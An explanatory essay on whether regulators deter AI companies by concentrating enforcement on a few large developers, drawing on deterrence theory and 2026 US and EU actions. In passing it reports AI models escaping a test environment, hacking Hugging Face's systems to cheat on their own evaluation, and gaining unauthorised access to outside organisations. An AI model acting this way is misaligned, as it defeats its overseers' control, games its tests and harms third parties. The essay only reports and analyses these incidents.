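# Selective enforcement against a few large AI developers as a deterrence strategy

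## What selective enforcement means and whom AI regulators have pursued

Selective enforcement means pursuing some of those who break a rule and not others. Most regulators practise it because they have too few investigators to pursue every suspect. A tax authority audits a small share of returns, and a competition authority opens a handful of cartel cases a year. Enforcers often bring their cases against well-known companies, hoping to deter the rest of the industry. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now also have to choose which companies to pursue.

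Suppose an agency has the resources for three cases a year, while thousands of companies and individuals build AI models or products that run on them. It could bring all three cases against the largest companies. The others might read about the cases and take more care. They might also conclude that the agency only pursues large companies and carry on as before, or take on the customers and projects that those companies have dropped. Whether penalties on a few firms restrain the rest depends on which reaction is most common, and the answer may differ by type of firm.

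### Who builds and who deploys

A large developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI (the American company behind ChatGPT), trains the most capable AI models at very high cost. An open-weight developer publishes a model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. A small deployer builds a product or service on a model, usually one that someone else made. One small deployer that has faced enforcement action is DoNotPay, an American start-up that sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer".

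Large developers and open-weight developers are overlapping categories. Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it was one of the largest companies in the world, so a fine on Meta would have penalized a developer of both kinds. The distinction still matters to an enforcer because it affects what a developer can do to comply. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls and can change or withdraw a model when a regulator orders it to. DeepSeek can stop distributing R1, but it cannot delete the copies that other people hold.

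### How a penalty deters

Analyses of deterrence usually start from a model that the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the model, a firm breaks a rule when its gain from doing so, g, is larger than the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the probability of being caught and sanctioned and F is the size of the sanction.

In a hypothetical example, an agency can bring three cases, 3,000 firms each gain €50,000 by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is €15 million. If the agency picks its cases at random, each firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined. The expected penalty is then €15,000, so every firm gains on average by skipping the test. If the agency instead picks its cases from the five largest developers, each of those five has a 60% chance of being fined and an expected penalty of €9 million, while the other 2,995 firms have no chance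 of being fined.

By this calculation, concentrating enforcement on five firms protects the public only from those five. The strategy could still work more broadly because firms act on their own estimates of p, and few know the true figure. A small company that sees OpenAI fined may raise its estimate even though the agency has no plan to investigate it, or it may correctly conclude that it is not a target.

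A firm's assets also limit the size of the sanction. A firm with €1 million in reachable assets can lose at most €1 million, whatever the statute allows. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, and larger fines don't deter such a party any further. Many small deployers, and individuals who publish altered models, are judgment-proof or close to it.

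Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of the party sanctioned. For example, OpenAI might tighten its testing after being fined. General deterrence is the effect on others who learn of the sanction. A ten-person company might tighten its own testing after reading about OpenAI's fine. An enforcer who pursues a few firms as a warning to others is counting on general deterrence.

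Spillover is any change in other firms' conduct, good or bad, that enforcement against one firm causes. Displacement, which economists also call leakage, is a narrower term for the movement of harmful activity from firms under enforcement to firms, places or sizes of firm that escape it. For example, if ChatGPT refuses to write a fraudster's messages and the fraudster downloads an open-weight model to write them instead, the activity has moved without decreasing.

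### When the law itself covers only large firms

Selectivity can begin before any enforcer makes a decision, because a legislature may write a statute whose rules apply only to firms above a size threshold. AI statutes usually measure size by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the upper tier of the European Union's AI Act all use such thresholds.

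| Law | Who bears the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | As in California, after amendments to the version the governor signed in December 2025 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
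| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, and of others that the European Commission designates | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must make some of the same disclosures, but civil penalties apply only to large developers. California also counts the computing used to retrain a model toward the threshold. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), interprets this as a step towards regulating the training process as well as the finished product.

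The penalties differ far more than the thresholds do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, an American penalty of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum of 3% is $600 million. Penalties can add up over multiple violations, and a developer that breaks its own published framework also risks other lawsuits. Still, a single American penalty could hardly outweigh the gain from releasing a leading model a month early, but the European maximum could.

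The EU places more duties on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk than on providers of other general-purpose models. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission announcement reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. This threshold covers many developers who are far from the frontier. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission, a model poses systemic risk if it is very capable or has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. Its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

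Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. Under certain conditions, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to draw up the technical documentation required of other providers, but it must still produce a copyright policy and a training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemption does not apply to open-source models in the systemic-risk tier, which also carry that tier's added duties.

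R1 gives reason to doubt how well a computing threshold identifies risky models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to revise the numbers, and if necessary the measure itself, as the technology changes.

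Small deployers fall outside these tiers. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission's powers over model providers create no new duties for a company that builds Claude or GPT into its own product. Other parts of the Act do apply to such a company. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry labels. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes enforcement of the Act as shared between the Commission and national authorities. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the heavier duties for "high-risk" uses to 2027 and 2028. For now, the EU's strongest AI powers therefore apply much more to those who make models than to those who use them.

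### When the enforcer picks

Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims by any seller, with no such thresholds. The agency chooses whom to pursue, within the limits that courts and constitutions set. The first notable American sweep under these rules targeted small companies.

In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over claims that its chatbot could substitute for a human lawyer. Three other cases, against Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, concerned schemes that promised buyers easy income from online shops and advertised AI as part of the method. The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could generate detailed customer reviews not based on any customer's experience. None of the five companies trained leading models.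 In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr.

Regulators also acted early against DeepSeek, an open-weight developer. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order concerned DeepSeek's chatbot service and did not affect the model weights it had published.

In the EU, meanwhile, duties for model providers applied from August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only in August 2026. In the year between, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. An AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026). The larger providers were also reluctant to share the training-data summary, which was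 already mandatory.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, and the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw two of its models. Incidents disclosed in July then shaped most of what regulators did for the rest of the year. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

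### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after those disclosures. It can now demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model in the EU, and impose fines. Providers based outside the EU are also covered, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the €15 million maximum exceeds 3% of turnover, so in principle a small provider risks a larger share of its sales than OpenAI does. In practice the EU tempers this. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists proportionality for small and medium-sized firms among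 the terms on which the Act's fines apply.

The AI Office has too few staff to investigate every provider above the 10²³ line, so it has to choose. Stan put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. The headline figure in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* is similar, with 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

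The AI Office chose a fairly broad group of companies for its first formal action. On 24 August it sent more than 30 companies documents headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU. The two subjects were safety and security, and copyright and transparency.

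Accounts differ on how the number divides between those subjects. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an agency report, gives more than 30 as the total. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had described the requests in an interview some days earlier. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which carries that interview, gives more than 30 as the number for the copyright questions alone and says only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Mätzler's account is compatible with Euractiv's, since he reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The Commission most likely sent one large mailing on copyright and a much smaller one on safety.

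In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal enquiries, regardless of their size.

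The Commission did not name the companies. Its spokesman said they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Asian recipients may well include Chinese developers, but the Commission has not confirmed that any recipient is Chinese or releases open-weight models. Open-weight developers are plausible targets of the copyright questions in particular, because their exemption does not cover the training-data summary.

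The Commission's own statements cast doubt, at least for August, on Huxiu's inclusion of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. Virkkunen said not every provider received the safety request, since the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, relaying Agence Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the EU's first formal act under its new powers was directed mainly at less famous developers.

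A request of this kind takes little effort to send and carries little immediate threat; most of the pressure on a provider comes from the steps that may follow. Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which governs these requests, requires the European Commission to state its legal basis, its purpose and the information it wants. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and can fine the company if it does not answer that one. It can also penalize false or misleading answers. Before ordering a provider to change or withdraw a model, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

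### From letters to lawsuits

The Commission hardened its tone towards the largest developers in September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters who asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

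On 14 October eight American states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main claim is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents especially, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. A secondary claim is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share the same counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Counting Florida's earlier case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

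Enforcers can bring only a few cases, and that shared text affects which ones they choose. Once one team has built a case against OpenAI, another state can join with much less work than it would need to start a case against a second company. This makes enforcers more likely to pursue a company that someone has already investigated, whether or not it is the most dangerous one. The attorneys general also had practice, since many of the claims resemble those that states had settled with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media.

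California's attorney general followed in November with a lawsuit calling OpenAI a public nuisance. The suit accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and American states have used the doctrine against makers of opioids and lead paint.

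The two legal theories differ in their remedies and in what they deter. State deception laws generally allow injunctions, civil penalties for each violation and repayment to consumers. In a nuisance case the usual remedy is abatement, an order to stop the harm or pay to repair it. A deception case requires a claim that proved false. OpenAI made many public statements about safety, but there is little basis for such a case against a developer who posts a model's weights without promising anything. Other firms could respond to the eight-state suits by promising less, without changing how they build or test. Nuisance does not depend on promises, so a win for California on that ground would matter to more developers than a win on deception. Iowa also brings a separate count that goes beyond advertising, over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

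In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. A fine would take longer still, because the procedure gives a company access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

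Such a case could also fail on scope. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, and Huxiu argues from the text that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research before placing them on the market. Stanciuc's account includes the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission loses on this point, other developers will learn that its powers begin at release, and it will be in a worse position as an enforcer than if it had not acted.

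### How concentrated the record is

Regulators have contacted many AI companies but have sued or formally investigated few, since those steps take far more resources than a letter. The Commission sent letters to more than 30 companies on three continents. Ten American states have sued, and all ten have sued OpenAI. The Commission is reportedly preparing two investigations, one of OpenAI and one of Anthropic. It has not yet fined anyone under its new powers over model providers, so any deterrent effect so far has come from the threat of a penalty and the publicity around it.

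In the most expensive cases, "a few large developers" is almost too broad a description of the targets. Google is as large as any of them, but none of the ten suits or reported investigations names it. According to Borak, Meta's models were also involved in the summer's hacking incidents, but the October questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Regulators do pursue small deployers and minor model providers, but for ordinary wrongs such as deception and missing documents. In its sweep, the FTC pursued five small sellers for false advertising and fake reviews, and the EU sent its copyright questions to whichever providers had not filed the form. The suits and requests over dangerous model behaviour have concentrated on the firms whose models made the news.

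This makes it hard for other firms to estimate their own chance of being pursued (p). OpenAI is very large, hundreds of millions of people know its product, and its models broke into another company's systems. Any of these could explain the lawsuits, and the enforcement record doesn't show which does, because all three apply to the same defendant. A start-up has reason to check its own test environment if it attributes the lawsuits to the break-in, but not if it attributes them to OpenAI's size and fame.

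## The case for concentrating enforcement on a few large developers

Supporters of concentrated enforcement can argue that the strategy may succeed even if other companies never learn why regulators picked OpenAI. If a regulator with few staff pursues many firms, the threat to each can easily be too weak to change its conduct. Pursuing a few firms hard can then prevent more violations, even if outsiders learn nothing from the cases.

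### Why an even spread can deter nobody

Lando and Shavell make this argument in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (working paper 2002, journal version 2004). In their example, every taxpayer can gain $100 by falsely claiming a deduction, the penalty is $1,000, and the tax authority can audit 6% of returns. The expected penalty is only $60, so everyone cheats. The authority then announces that it will audit only the half of taxpayers whose surnames begin with A to M. Their audit rate doubles to 12%, which raises their expected penalty to $120, so they stop cheating. Taxpayers from N to Z still cheat. Since the two groups were equally dishonest before the change, the improvement comes entirely from concentrating the audits.

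The same arithmetic applies to a regulator of ten firms. Suppose each firm gains 30 from a violation, the fine is 100, the regulator can investigate two firms a year, and an investigation always uncovers a violation.

| Firms sharing the two investigations | Chance of investigation for each | Expected penalty | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 28.6% | 28.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 33.3% | 33.3 | 6 |
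| 2 | 100% | 100 | 2 |

This regulator can deter at most six firms. If it adds a seventh, the expected penalty drops below 30 and all seven violate. It can also concentrate enforcement too much. If it investigates the same two firms every year, each is sure to be fined for a violation, which makes the expected penalty more than three times what is needed to deter them and leaves the other eight firms free to violate.

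The model therefore supports concentrating enforcement, but often on a wider group than the few largest companies. In the earlier example of 3,000 firms, a one-in-300 chance of the €15 million fine is enough to outweigh the €50,000 gain from skipping a test, so the agency could deter almost 900 firms by announcing that its three cases will come from that group. If it reserved all three cases for the top five, those firms would face a much larger threat than needed to deter them, and the others would face none. Ten American states have sued OpenAI. If three or four suits would have changed its conduct as much, the rest might have done more good against other companies, although each state also has its own residents to compensate.

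Lando and Shavell turn the example into a general rule. For each probability of punishment p, they calculate the benefit to society compared with no enforcement, which is the harm prevented minus the gains that deterred people give up. Dividing this by p gives the benefit per unit of enforcement effort, which peaks at a probability p*. P is the probability everyone would face if enforcement were spread evenly. If P is no higher than p*, the best policy is to enforce at p* on a share P/p* of the population and leave the rest alone. In the ten-firm example, p* is 0.3 and P is 0.2, so the share is two-thirds, which rounds down to six firms. If P is higher than p*, the regulator should give everyone some attention, though two different levels of enforcement may still work best.

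Focusing enforcement loses its advantage when most firms have little to gain from breaking the rule. If eight of the ten firms gained only 10, spreading enforcement evenly, with an expected penalty of 20, would deter all eight, while focusing on six would deter only six. This probably applies to some AI duties. Publishing a summary of training data is a small burden compared with delaying the release of a leading model, so a weak threat sent to many companies may be enough to get the summaries published. The AI Office's copyright letters in August fit that reasoning. Concentrating enforcement makes more sense for the more burdensome duties, such as holding back a model until testing is complete.

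Lando and Shavell list three further conditions. Firms must know who is in the focus group. If the regulator keeps its choice secret, every firm assumes an average chance of investigation, and deterrence is the same as if enforcement were spread evenly. Staff numbers must also be roughly fixed, because an agency that can hire more investigators at a constant cost should enforce equally everywhere. AI regulators meet this condition for now, since investigators need training and legislatures control the budget.

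The most important condition is that activity does not move to firms outside the focus. Drivers can avoid enforcement by taking a different road, whereas taxpayers are unlikely to change their surnames to avoid an audit. In the ten-firm example, the four firms outside the focus go on violating. If they win customers from the six that now comply, the number of violators falls but the harm may not. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman 2016), written under a contract with the tobacco company Altria, applies the model to shops that sell smuggled cigarettes. It argues that focusing still helps as long as some of the trade does not shift to other shops. Total illicit trade does fall in that case, but the size of the drop depends on the share that moves.

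### Reaching firms beyond the first targets

So far the other four firms have no reason to comply. The regulator could give them one by making membership of the focus group depend on past conduct. In a 1988 model by Harrington, which Prieger and colleagues summarise, the regulator inspects known violators often and everyone else occasionally. Firms outside the group then comply partly to stay out of it. The occasional inspections are essential, because a small developer that no regulator ever checks can't be moved into the group. Prieger and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on what firms know and what compliance costs them.

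*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) proposes a more ambitious method, dynamic concentration. The enforcer concentrates on one group until it stops offending, then uses the freed capacity to threaten the next group. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) explains the logic with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it.

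Now the enforcer announces that if both offend, it will punish Al. Al is certain to lose $15 if he offends, so he obeys. Bob is then the only possible offender and faces the same certain loss, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes nobody. In theory it could extend the list to Charlie, Dan and any number of others, since nobody wants to be the first offender on the list.

A parking lot example from *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) shows how this could work over time. Each of 1,000 commuters can pay $10 to park legally or park illegally and risk a $30 ticket. One ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected cost of a ticket is $3 per person, so everyone keeps parking illegally. If nearly everyone parked legally, the few offenders would be certain to get a ticket, so legal parking would also sustain itself. The tipping point is 300 illegal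 parkers, where the expected cost of a ticket is exactly $10.

To get from the bad state to the good one, the ticket-writer starts at the front of the lot every day. The 100 cars nearest the front are then certain to get a ticket, and their owners learn this and start to leave. When 20 of those spaces are empty, the ticket-writer's 100 tickets reach back to space 120, and the zone keeps growing until it covers the lot. Kleiman adds that announcing the zone in advance with a sign or a flyer would speed this up, if the authority can carry out what it announces. Failed bluffs make later threats less believable. Commuters could defeat the system by agreeing to park illegally on the same day, though 1,000 strangers would struggle to arrange that. A handful of AI developers with a common trade association would find it easier to coordinate their resistance.

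For AI, the most important condition is whether the regulator is short of capacity to detect violations or to punish them. As Prieger and colleagues point out, the model treats detection as free and punishment as scarce, and the method loses its advantage as detection becomes more expensive. The ten-firm example shows why. Suppose the regulator can see every violation without investigating, can prosecute two firms a year, and publishes an order of priority. The first two firms comply because they would certainly be fined for a violation. The third and fourth are then next in line, so they comply too, and so on until all ten do. Now suppose the regulator has to investigate to find a violation and can manage only two investigations. The six firms in the focus group comply because each has a one-in-three chance of being investigated. Their compliance doesn't free the investigators to move to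 the other four firms, because the six would then lose their reason to comply.

AI rules include some duties that outsiders can easily check and others that they can't. Anyone can see whether a developer has published its safety framework or training-data summary, so a regulator could work down a list of companies that have not. Outsiders usually learn whether a developer tested a model properly, or kept it contained during the test, only from the company or from an investigation. The lawsuits and requests of 2026 are mostly about this kind of conduct, where dynamic concentration helps least.

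Slow procedures add to the difficulty. The ticket-writer in the parking lot moves on the same day, while a state that sues OpenAI ties up its lawyers for years, even if the company changes its practices in the first month. The EU's structured dialogue could release staff sooner because it can end in binding commitments without a long court case, but the Commission would still have to monitor whether the provider keeps them.

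The best practical evidence for the method comes from street crime. In Boston in the mid-1990s, police and social workers met gang members face to face, told them which kinds of violence would bring a concentrated response, and offered help to those who stopped. Other American cities copied the approach. According to Prieger and colleagues, a 2012 review by Braga and Weisburd covered 11 evaluations of such programmes, and all but one found a statistically significant fall in crime. But enforcement budgets may have risen at the same time, and the offers of help may explain part of the effect. The police also delivered their warnings in person to people they knew by name, which an AI regulator could do with ten developers but not with ten thousand deployers. Kleiman and Kilmer wrote only that their results "may have implications" for regulation.

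### Making every firm avoid being the worst

Lemos and Stein's *Strategic Enforcement* (2010) describes a mechanism that works without a published list, in which the enforcer pursues only the worst violators and tolerates the rest. Suppose the fine is $5,000 for an average violation and $10,000 for an extreme one, and both kinds of violator have a 50% chance of being fined. Moving from an average violation to an extreme one then adds $2,500 to the expected fine. If the enforcer instead ignores average violators and fines 90% of extreme ones, the same move adds $9,000.

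Because "worst" is relative, the threat then spreads to lesser violators. On a road with a 55 mph limit, a driver doing 70 doesn't stand out while others are doing 80. Once the fastest drivers slow down, police start stopping the driver doing 70, who then has to slow down too, which exposes whoever is doing 67. Lemos and Stein call this a cascaded retreat. They expect it to stop at some level that most violators regard as safe, so it reduces the severity of violations more reliably than their number.

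The method works only if violators can't agree on a common level of misconduct, the threat to punish the worst of them is credible, and the enforcer can rank their conduct. It works best when nobody can predict where the cutoff will fall. The US tax authority, for example, scores returns with a secret formula, so a taxpayer who inflates deductions can't tell how much will trigger an audit and has reason to claim less than others seem to.

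Selective enforcement suits AI well because no regulator can yet specify in detail what counts as adequate testing of a frontier model. Lemos and Stein argue that comparing firms is most useful where the standard is vague, because an enforcer can often identify the most reckless firm without defining the right amount of care. For example, a developer that tests for two weeks when its rivals test for three months stands out under almost any definition.

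But developers can also watch one another. Each can read the safety frameworks that California requires the others to publish, and do just enough not to stand out. Lemos and Stein see this risk with drivers, who can match the speed of traffic without communicating. Published frameworks could raise the weakest developer towards the average and then keep everyone there. An enforcer could disrupt this by comparing what companies actually do, which is harder for competitors to see, but that again requires investigators.

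This theory differs from a policy of pursuing large developers in a more basic way. The retreat starts because any firm might turn out to be the worst. If regulators choose companies by size, a 20-person company knows it won't be chosen, however badly it behaves. Ranking by total harm would select the largest developers, since a flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users does more damage than the same flaw in an obscure one, but small firms would again feel safe. To deter small firms too, regulators have to rank by recklessness and occasionally prosecute a small firm that ranks first.

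A regulator cannot get the full benefit of every theory at once. Lando and Shavell's focus group must know it is being targeted, and dynamic concentration requires a public order of priority, but cascaded retreat works best when firms are uncertain. One workable combination is to announce which companies are under scrutiny and leave some doubt about which will be added.

Lemos and Stein describe a related plan by the legal scholar Rachel Harmon for American police departments. She urged the Justice Department to target large departments, publish a list of those it suspects of the worst misconduct, and sue where an investigation confirms it. The Justice Department would also promise not to investigate or sue any department that adopts a standard set of reforms, so departments far down the list would know how to protect themselves. An AI regulator could make a similar offer and tell smaller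 developers which tests and safeguards would keep them off its list. Without such an offer, a developer alarmed by the OpenAI suits still has to guess what would satisfy a prosecutor.

### Why large AI developers make suitable targets

The case for choosing large AI developers rests on facts about the industry, beginning with how few of them there are. The theories themselves don't favor large companies as targets. In Lando and Shavell's model, choosing targets by letter of the alphabet works just as well.

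Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten American firms that build the most advanced AI systems. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is titled *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. It proposes that laws on frontier risks apply to companies rather than to particular models or uses. For example, the rules might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper addresses who should have legal duties and does not claim that penalizing these firms would deter others, but it supplies much of the argument for concentrating enforcement on them.

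Supporters of this approach argue that many dangers come from how a company operates. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee, and a rule about a model's properties covers none of this. Supporters compare AI developers with banks, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills don't change after shipping. A spending threshold also spares start-ups the cost of compliance and saves regulators' attention, which supporters expect to stay scarce even if money is plentiful.

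The small number of firms also removes the main weakness of the ten-firm example, in which concentration left four violators alone. If only six companies can create a certain danger, a regulator with two investigations a year can deter all six. The case for concentration is strongest for dangers of this kind, where it depends on neither spillover nor dynamic concentration.

The case for concentrating enforcement on a few large developers holds only while the danger stays with those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that highly dangerous capabilities could spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. DeepSeek's R1 was an early sign of how cheaply leading capabilities can spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose their own dangers, such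 as sophisticated deception by AI agents during training. On how to regulate everything behind the frontier, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". Their reply is a reason to regulate large developers, but it does not show that enforcement against them would be sufficient.

A company might also try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely succeed. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

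#### Money and reputation

Large developers can pay large fines. Polinsky and Shavell show in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) that even the highest possible fine deters too little when violators can't afford to pay large fines. A regulator that can bring few cases also deters more firms with each case when the firms have more assets to lose. If the 3,000 firms in the earlier example had only €1 million each, three cases a year could deter fewer than 60 of them instead of almost 900.

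This advantage disappears if the statute caps the fine at a low figure, as California's does, because the threat then doesn't grow with the company's wealth. Supporters can point to the EU's cap of 3% of turnover, and to orders that restrict a product. In June, a US government order made Anthropic withdraw two models for weeks, and the sales lost in such cases grow with the size of the business. Large developers also depend on the trust of banks, hospitals and governments. But damage to reputation punishes some violations more than others, since a customer may leave over a leak of its own data but ignore a missing safety report.

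Large companies can also spend more on lawyers. If a case against one takes twice the resources, the regulator in the ten-firm example can manage one investigation a year instead of two, and the largest group it can deter shrinks from six firms to three. Lemos and Stein see this difficulty as a reason for deliberate targeting. They argue that enforcers who are free to choose any case drift towards easy ones against small offenders, while sophisticated violators gain practical immunity. The FTC's first AI sweep, which targeted five small sellers, may be an example, though those sellers' claims also harmed consumers. A firm policy of pursuing large developers would counter that drift, and states can share the cost, as the eight that sued OpenAI together did.

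#### How much outsiders can see

Supporters also argue that a regulator can watch a large developer more easily than thousands of small firms. Anyone can buy access to ChatGPT and test it. Journalists cover OpenAI, thousands of people have worked there, and California requires it to make disclosures. A regulator has none of these sources of information about a person who alters an open-weight model on a home computer.

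Much of what regulators know about the most serious conduct, however, comes from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves, and formal questions from the Commission followed. A rival might conclude that it is safer to examine its own models less closely and say less about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a version of this problem, arguing that if a law applied only to developers whose models show dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to search for those properties, even though the public depends on them to do so.

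A threshold based on spending avoids part of this, because a company can't escape the rules by staying ignorant. Mandatory incident reporting also helps, since it makes silence a violation. Neither removes the incentive entirely, because a developer that must report what it finds still decides how hard to look. A regulator that penalises candid companies most heavily will also weaken the visibility that made them good targets. Concentrating enforcement on large developers therefore works better when companies that disclose promptly receive clearly lower penalties.

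#### Control over the firms that build on their models

Many small deployers send every customer request to a model that a large developer runs on its own servers. The developer can therefore forbid certain uses in its terms, train the model to refuse them, monitor the traffic for signs of abuse, and close accounts. If a regulator forces OpenAI to prevent its models from giving dangerous medical advice, an app that runs on those models changes as soon as OpenAI updates them, even if the app's owner has never heard of the case.

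This is the best argument that enforcement against large developers would affect small deployers, because it does not depend on small deployers reading about a fine and revising their estimate of p. It also puts the duty on the party with the relevant knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that users can rarely detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training, let alone fix them. To show the burden of putting the duty on users instead, they cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required companies that use AI in consequential decisions to write risk plans and impact assessments. By their reading, the bill could have covered a firm that merely advertised a job on social media.

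A developer can control only the use that passes through its servers. DoNotPay's offence was its advertising, and a company that supplies the model for a chatbot sees the chatbot's requests but not its advertisements. Enforcers still have to pursue the deployer in cases like that. If a deployer downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, the developer cannot monitor the traffic or cut off access.

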